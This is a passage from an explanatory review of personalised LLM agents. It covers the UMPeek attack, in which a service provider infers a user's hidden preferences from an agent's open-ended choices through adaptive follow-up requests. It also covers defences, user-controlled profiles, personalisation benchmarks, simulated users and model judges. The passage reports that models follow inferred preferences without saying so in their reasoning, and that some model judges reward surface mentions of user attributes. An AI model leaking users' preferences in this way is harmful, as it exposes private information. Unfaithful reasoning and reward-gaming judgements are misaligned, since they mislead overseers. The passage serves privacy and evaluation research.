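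*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* describes one such attack, UMPeek. The attacker is someone the agent is meant to deal with, such as a service provider. They can send only ordinary requests, and can't see the agent's memory or ask about it.

UMPeek infers a user's preferences from choices an agent makes that the attacker's request left open. Suppose it asks for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent recommends vegetarian places. UMPeek hypothesises that the user is vegetarian and repeats the request to see whether the agent does so again. It then changes the task, for example by asking the agent to arrange catering. Another vegetarian choice supports the hypothesis, while a meat-heavy menu counts against it. If the attacker had asked for meat, the menu would reveal nothing about the user. UMPeek keeps a claim only if it has enough support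 and no choice contradicts it. It picks further requests to distinguish between the remaining explanations.

The researchers tested UMPeek on nearly 49,000 cases, using four datasets and three memory systems. The datasets covered multiple-choice questions, everyday tasks, tool use and questions about long conversations. With up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek's claims about users had an F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for the best of seven other attacks. The attacks designed to extract stored text or hidden prompts recovered almost nothing, because the agent revealed neither. On a smaller, balanced set of cases, UMPeek scored 0.65 when it chose each request based on earlier answers, but only 0.28 when it sent about the same number of requests in a fixed order.

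The attack also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests, its average F1 was 0.50, while the best rival scored 0.18. The test covered only 20 invented users per service, and the researchers first checked that the service had kept the targeted preference. The scores therefore measure how easily an attacker can recover a preference that a service has stored and uses, but not how much of a typical user's profile is at risk.

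The researchers tried three defences. One checks whether each response discloses something inappropriate, and another considers how the other party might use it. After 16 follow-ups, UMPeek still recovered about 65% as much with the first defence, and 90% as much with the second, as it did with no defence. Both examine responses one at a time, so they can miss what is revealed by responses that look harmless on their own, such as a vegetarian menu.

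The third defence works out what the agent would have chosen without knowing anything about the user. Once the choices that differ from this have revealed too much, it withholds them. This reduced UMPeek's average F1 to 0.19 but also withheld some useful personalisation. On one dataset, agents scored 0.48 on their tasks with this defence, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 for the other two, although the first defence lowered task scores more on two other datasets. The researchers found no setting that both stopped the attack and kept the agent as useful as before.

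This trade-off is hard to avoid. The agent is useful to Ruth because it makes different choices for her than it would for anyone else, and those differences reveal her preferences. It could still limit what others see. For example, it could download the details of every flight to Lisbon and compare them privately, so that the airline sees only the final booking. It would also reveal less to observers if it used her preferences only where appropriate.

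### Profiles that people can read and move

*From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should control the profiles that agents use, and contrasts three kinds. A shop or video site keeps a platform profile, usually as numbers that users can't read, and designs it to serve its own goals. An assistant's profile can be in plain language, so the user can inspect and correct it. The paper goes further and proposes a "user-controlled intent layer", which would hold lasting preferences as well as temporary goals, exceptions and limits on what the agent may do.

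Ruth's record might include three entries: she will pay up to $300 extra for a nonstop flight on her own trips, she wants no work email this week, and her agent must ask before spending more than $1,000. The first entry would give the agent a reason not to buy her colleague the $900 nonstop. The agent would still have to apply the condition correctly, and in the HabitusMem experiments described earlier, storing the situations in which a preference applies did little by itself to improve accuracy.

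A readable profile would help most with false entries. Ruth could delete a false note that she doesn't want warnings, especially if the profile showed that it came from a web page. Cahyono recommends recording the source of each memory and refusing to store preferences taken from web pages. But reading the profile wouldn't tell Ruth when the agent had used an entry. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) found that models often follow a preference inferred from emails or browsing without saying so in their written reasoning.

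Liu and colleagues also want profiles to be portable. If Ruth switched to another company's assistant, she could take her profile with her instead of teaching the new one her habits, and a company could less easily keep her as a customer merely because it knows them. However, a profile that combines her travel, health and shopping could reveal more than any one company knows now. Liu and colleagues therefore say that users must be able to share only part of a profile, limit what a service does with it, check how the service has used it, and withdraw access.

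Their paper argues for such profiles and sets out research problems, but doesn't test a working system. UMPeek also shows a limit to this kind of control. A hotel that never received Ruth's profile could still learn part of it from her agent's choices, and withdrawing access wouldn't erase what the hotel had learned.

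## Testing whether an agent understands its user

Ruth could read her profile and find that an agent has stored something false about her, but that wouldn't show her how well it infers what she hasn't said. To measure that, a researcher has to compare the agent's guesses with the right answers, and then work out what score it would have reached without understanding her.

### Building a test

A researcher can test an agent on real or simulated users. Real users are slow to recruit, leave gaps in their records and sometimes contradict themselves. The researcher sets a simulated user's preferences in advance, so the agent's guesses are easy to check, but the results apply to real people only if the simulated user behaves like them.

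The researcher also has to decide what counts as the right answer. It could come from a survey of Ruth, from her later behaviour, such as the purchases used in APeB, or from hired raters or a model judging on her behalf. These sources can disagree. An agent that predicts Ruth will eat crisps tonight may be right according to her behaviour but wrong according to a survey in which she says she wants to stop.

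A test of whether an agent understands its user needs controls, which are versions of the test that show how much of the score has other causes. In an invented example, Ruth answers 100 questions about her preferences, each with four options, and a model tries to predict her answers. Random guessing would get 25 right. With no information about her, the model gets 33 right because it knows what people usually like, and after reading her log it gets 49. If it gets 41 after reading a stranger's log instead, half of the 16-point gain comes from things that any participant's log would reveal, such as what sort of people joined the study, and only 8 points are specific to Ruth. A stranger's log can also mislead the model, so the test needs the version with no log as well.

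Pooling guesses across users can hide an agent's failure with most of them. Suppose an agent makes 90 guesses about one person and gets 81 right, then makes 10 guesses about each of nine others and gets five right for each. Its pooled score is 70%, but its average score per person is only 54%. A developer who wants an agent that works for most users should look at the average per person.

### JARVIS-Bench

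JARVIS-Bench, the November 2026 benchmark that includes the mood task described earlier, is closer to real people's lives than most tests. Zhang and colleagues recruited 70 people to keep daily logs in a phone app. Each person also wrote a profile and answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The final benchmark covers 42 of them, who kept logs for 28 to 44 days. It leaves out the other 28 because 14 had logged too little, six hadn't finished the survey, and eight didn't confirm that the finished record resembled their own life.

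This needed confirming because about half of the roughly 440 events in each record are synthetic. One model condensed the person's profile and survey answers into a digest, then used it to write extra events around the real ones, including clues to about 20 of the 100 answers. The clues are behaviours, such as a late dinner, and never restate a survey question.

The researchers had 54 models choose the answer each person had given. The table shows the average accuracy, the best model's accuracy and that of one small model. Random guessing would score 25%.

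| What the model received | Average of 54 models | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 34.8% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| First 14 days of the log | 45.4% | 51.2% | 43.5% |
| Full log | 47.2% | 55.0% | 32.8% |
| Full log and profile | 50.7% | 58.9% | 40.3% |
| Full log, profile and survey digest | 61.7% | 73.2% | 50.0% |

The full log raised the average score by about 12 points, nearly all of them from the first two weeks, and the written profile added another 3.5. But Qwen3.5-9B did worse with the full log than with none, so more history doesn't always help. With only 42 people, small gaps between models aren't reliable evidence that one is better. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 54.7% with the full log and 72.9% when given everything, which is too close to GPT-6 Astra to tell which is better.

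The last row is a ceiling that no real agent is likely to reach, because the digest comes from the survey answers that the model has to predict. The digest is deliberately vague and doesn't name any question or option. Even with the digest, GPT-6 Astra got more than a quarter of the answers wrong.

The digest also shaped the synthetic events, so it matters how much models can learn from the real events alone. Zhang and colleagues tested this with four models.

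| Model | No history | Real events only | First 14 days, real and synthetic | Full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.7% | 38.1% | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 36.0% | 38.6% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.8% | 38.7% | 43.5% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 35.2% | 30.8% | 43.5% | 32.8% |

Real events raised the accuracy of the three stronger models by only 3 to 5 points, while the full log raised it by 11 to 14 points. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because the first 14 days, like the real events, make up at most about half of the full log, yet all four models did far better with the first 14 days than with the real events. Most of the gain from the log therefore seems to come from events written by a model that had a digest of the answers, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the synthetic events mainly make an existing signal denser.

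This makes 47.2% a poor estimate of what an agent could learn from a month of someone's real activity. The 38% to 39% that the stronger models scored with real events is more relevant, although newer models might do better and people's own logs leave out much of what they do. The benchmark is more reliable for comparing models. When the researchers rebuilt the records of 15 people using a different model to write the events, the ranking of five tested models stayed the same.

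### What is missing from the comparison

JARVIS-Bench has no control that uses another person's history, so some of the 12-point gain may come from general knowledge about the participants. Three quarters of them live in the United States and most sleep late, which a model could learn from almost any of the logs.

It also has no score for an outside human who reads the same log. Zhang and colleagues left this out because a stranger can't know someone's preferences better than that person does. That is true, but the comparison would show how much can be inferred from the log. If careful readers also got about 55% of the answers right, GPT-6 Astra would be close to the best score the log allows. If they got 80%, it would be missing clues that people can see. Without the comparison, we can't tell how many of the remaining 45% a better model could get right.

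Having participants retake the survey would also help. If their answers change after a month, the highest accuracy any model can reach is below 100%. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were already somewhat inconsistent after three days.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether preferences carry over from one area of life to another. The researchers removed all the events from one area and measured the change in accuracy on questions about that area. For three sizes of GPT-5, removing leisure events lowered accuracy on leisure questions by an average of 12.8 points, while removing daily routine events lowered accuracy on routine questions by only 0.7 points. This result shows that leisure questions depend on leisure events, which is closer to the opposite of transfer, although Zhang and colleagues call leisure the dominant source of transfer. Better evidence would be an improvement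 on questions about food when the log contains only leisure events. MPT tests this harder kind of inference with flights and restaurants.

### Predicting when someone wants help

An assistant that acts unprompted also has to judge when its help is welcome. In JARVIS-Bench, participants flagged events where they would have liked an agent's help and explained why. Ten models from the Qwen, Gemma and GPT-5 families then judged 254 events from 15 people, 111 of them flagged.

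An agent that always says yes would catch all 111 and raise 143 false alarms. Its recall is 100% and its precision is 111/254, or 43.7%, which gives:

F1 = 2 × 0.437 × 1 / (0.437 + 1) = 60.8%

When the ten models read text, their pooled F1 scores ranged from 53.8% to 70.5%. Four scored below 60.8% with text, and six did with photographs. The models also had to describe what help the person wanted, and their reasons matched the participant's in at best 40% of the flagged events. A model can therefore get a respectable F1 score while often failing to identify what the person needs.

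Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had the best pooled score, but its average across people was only 45.1%. Its high pooled score came mostly from people with many events in the test.

The test also overrepresented flagged events, which made up 44% of it but only about 5% of all the real events participants logged. Suppose an agent offers help at 80% of the moments when someone wants it and 40% of the moments when they don't. Its F1 on this test would be 69%, close to the best score. But over 1,000 real events, it would make 40 welcome offers and 380 unwelcome ones, so Ruth would probably switch it off.

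### Tests that make the agent do something

Choosing survey answers is different from serving a user, and two benchmarks from August 2026 have models produce their own output instead. For *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) created 12-week histories for 150 synthetic users, covering clothing, food, housing and travel. They used anonymised records from a commercial platform to guide a language model, then deleted the real records. The timing of the synthetic users' activities matched that of real users about as closely as two groups of real users matched each other, but the synthetic users' spending was less realistic.

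In LUNAR, models answer 300 requests, such as a question about a hotel booking. GPT-5.1 rates each answer from 1 to 5, where 2 means an answer that would suit anybody. Without the user's history, the 19 models averaged between 1.8 and 2.3. With the whole history, they averaged between 1.8 and 3.9. With only the relevant records, every model improved further, and Kimi-K2.6 scored highest at 4.07.

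An agent in everyday use would have to find the relevant records itself. Retrieving 30 similar records scored an average of 0.21 points higher than using facts condensed by Mem0, but 16 of the 19 models did better still with the whole history. Models that personalised more also tended to expose more of the user's private behaviour in their answers. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score with the whole history but did poorly on privacy, while Kimi-K2.6 scored almost as high and did better on privacy.

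*From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced IBA-Bench, which has 6,962 tasks based on 400 invented personas. Models have to write something, such as a travel plan, or fill in the details of a tool call, such as a food order. The evidence is hard to find because only about one in 100 turns of the user's past conversations bears on the task. The evidence can also conflict. For example, a user who likes spicy food has just had a wisdom tooth out and asks the agent to order dinner. The agent should order something soft, but agents typically order something spicy, even though they can recall the extraction when asked.

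Every model Song and colleagues tested answered questions about preferences better than it acted on them, which agrees with the results of *Know It, Act on It*. GPT-5.1 met 69% of the users' requirements, and DeepSeek-V3.2 met 67%. IBA-Agent, a system that searches the history in several ways and plans how to apply the preferences it finds, raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score to 82%.

| | JARVIS-Bench | LUNAR | IBA-Bench |
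|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 42 real people | 150 synthetic users based on real records | 400 invented personas |
| History | Daily logs, about half synthetic | Synthetic app records | Synthetic conversations |
| Task | Choose the person's survey answers | Answer a request | Write text or fill in a tool call |
| What counts as right | The person's own answers | A model's list of what a good answer should include | Preferences fixed by the researchers |
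| Who scores it | Exact match | One model | Three models |

PersonaMem-v2, from December 2025, also uses synthetic users. In their comparison of benchmarks, Zhang, Huang and colleagues classify it as covering several areas of daily life, more than one language, and data other than text. Like IBA-Bench, it tests whether a model can recover preferences that someone wrote into a history, which may be easier or harder than recovering a real person's preferences.

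The scores of these benchmarks aren't comparable, but all three suggest that finding the right evidence matters more than having a lot of it. In JARVIS-Bench, most of the gain came from the first two weeks, and in LUNAR, irrelevant records lowered every model's score. In IBA-Bench, scores were higher on tasks with two pieces of evidence than on tasks with one, but often fell with a third. Larger models didn't always score higher. Qwen3-32B did worse than Qwen3-8B with LUNAR's full histories, although larger models within the same release generally did better in JARVIS-Bench.

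The benefit of having a user's history seems to vary between benchmarks. The history raised Kimi-K2.6's score in LUNAR from 2.27 to 3.83, whereas the real events in JARVIS-Bench barely helped. This is probably because every request in LUNAR has useful evidence somewhere in the history. The researchers looked for records that would improve a generic answer and, where necessary, had a model write them. Nobody did this for the real events in JARVIS-Bench, and a person's log may contain nothing relevant to many of the 100 questions. IBA-Bench's main comparison can't show how much a history helps, because every model in it had access to the history.

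### Whether simulated users behave like people

Many experiments on personal agents, including most of those on when to ask questions, rely on simulated users, usually language models told to act as users with certain traits. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes several studies that compared simulated users with real ones. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks and found that many simulators were too polite and forgiving, which made the agent's job easier. Naous and colleagues trained simulators on real conversations, and assistants did substantially worse with these more realistic users. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulators imitated some demographic groups and dialects better than others, so a test could miss that an agent serves some people badly.

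A simulator can also produce conversations that are each convincing but vary too little as a set. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) therefore groups users' behaviours and compares how common each group is among real and simulated users. The comparison could show, for example, that hardly any simulated users give up halfway through a task.

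*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that changing one detail for a simulated user may also change others that the researcher meant to hold fixed. Suppose a researcher raises the price of a flight from $600 to $900 to see whether a simulated Ruth still buys it. The higher price may lead the model to simulate a Ruth who is rich or travelling for work. The result then combines the effect of the price with the effect of these changes to Ruth. In an experiment with real people, random assignment would keep the two groups of buyers alike.

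The most direct way to check a simulated user is to run the same study with real and simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) pairs each human participant with a simulated twin, which receives the person's demographics, stated values and instructions for the assistant. In one version, the twin reads the person's conversations with four models and then ranks the models. In a harder version, it has its own conversations with the models before ranking them. Comparing the two versions can show whether a simulator makes mistakes in judging answers or in behaving like the person.

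### Whether model judges agree with people

Developers also use language models to score personalised answers, because asking people is slow and expensive. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) compared models with people at three stages of personalisation, using 550 real chatbot conversations from 50 users. Three hired annotators made the human judgements.

At the first stage, Llama 3.3 70B extracted facts and preferences from the conversations. The share that annotators doubted or rejected was 22 percentage points higher for real conversations than for synthetic ones. Just over half of the doubtful ones were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone is learning French. Others mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as work experience in a fictional cover letter. A test that uses only synthetic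 conversations would therefore make this stage look easier than it is.

At the second stage, people and models decided which of a user's attributes should affect the answer to a new request. Each person selected about 20% of the attributes, while the models selected 40% to 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with each other more (0.60) than people did (0.43), but agreement between models and people was only 0.30. Adding more model judges may therefore produce a strong consensus that people don't share.

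At the third stage, five models wrote a generic answer and a personalised one to the same request. People rated 55% of the personalised answers as no better than the generic ones. Poor selection of attributes doesn't explain this, because the models had the attributes that most annotators considered relevant. People's average rating was 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference. When the five models acted as judges, their average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.0.

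The correlation between the models' ratings and people's was between 0.11 and 0.38. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest correlation, but it also inflated its ratings the most. Some of the disagreement comes from the annotators themselves, whose ratings had a correlation of only 0.33 with each other. They were also judging on behalf of users they had never met. The study therefore shows that models are poor substitutes for outside raters, but those raters may not be good judges of what Ruth wants either. However, the people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions, and they also liked personalised answers less than automated judges did.

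Some models used as judges seem to reward the appearance of personalisation. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers that explicitly mentioned the user's attributes (e.g. "Given your interest in machine learning"), although these mentions made little difference to people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave such answers lower ratings. Models that wrote these phrases more often also tended to reward them more, but this pattern is based on only five models. If a developer used the same model to write and judge answers, it might favour answers that share its writing habits.

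In *PersEvalBench* (2026), the best reported model judge recognised 64% of the answers that should have used more information about the user, while both human annotators recognised 94%. Judges often labelled these answers as too personalised. False alarms also matter, because a judge that called every answer in the benchmark too personalised would catch 68% of all the errors but reject every good answer.

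Changing the judge can change which agent scores highest. The table shows how the three judges in IBA-Bench scored the same outputs. Claude Code is a general-purpose agent, and the last three systems all ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

| System | Judge: DeepSeek-V3.2 | Judge: Qwen3-30B | Judge: Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.0 | 69.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude Code | 60.9 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
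| IBA-Agent | 76.7 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

Every judge ranked IBA-Agent first, so that result is fairly secure. But one judge scored Claude Code 3 points above plain DeepSeek-V3.2, while the other two scored it more than 7 points below. GPT-5.1's score varied by 17 points between judges, more than the gap between most of the models in the benchmark.

Other studies report much better agreement with people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), a model judge agreed with the majority of human annotators in 90% of cases. The annotators chose the more personalised and useful of two answers from small models, some before fine-tuning and some after, so the better answer may have been easy to pick in many pairs. In LUNAR, the judge and three annotators agreed on about 77% of comparisons of personalisation, though they checked only 40 answers. In JARVIS-Bench,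 the judge that compared a model's reason for offering help with the participant's own reason agreed almost perfectly with five annotators (0.91 on the scale above).

These results suggest that a model is a better judge when it has a specific answer for comparison. Checking whether two explanations mean the same thing takes reading comprehension, but judging whether Ruth would welcome a mention of her back injury requires the understanding that the test is supposed to measure. Giving the judge a persona doesn't reliably solve this problem. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) tested personas for judging search results and found no consistent improvement in agreement with people.

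### Checking a claim of personalisation

Someone reading that an agent "understands its users" can check the following:

- **The users.** If they or their histories are partly synthetic, look for a separate score on the real part.
- **The right answer.** Check whether it came from the user, the user's behaviour, an outsider or a model.
- **The controls.** Compare the score with the same model's score without a history and, ideally, with a stranger's. For yes-or-no questions, work out what always giving the same answer would score.
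- **The average.** Look for the number of people tested and a score averaged over people.
- **The task.** An agent that can state a preference may not act on it, so look for a test of the action the agent will actually take. It should include cases where the agent ought to ignore the preference or do nothing, about as often as these occur in everyday use.
- **The judge.** If a model did the scoring, check how often it agreed with people on the same task, and whether another judge would pick the same winner.
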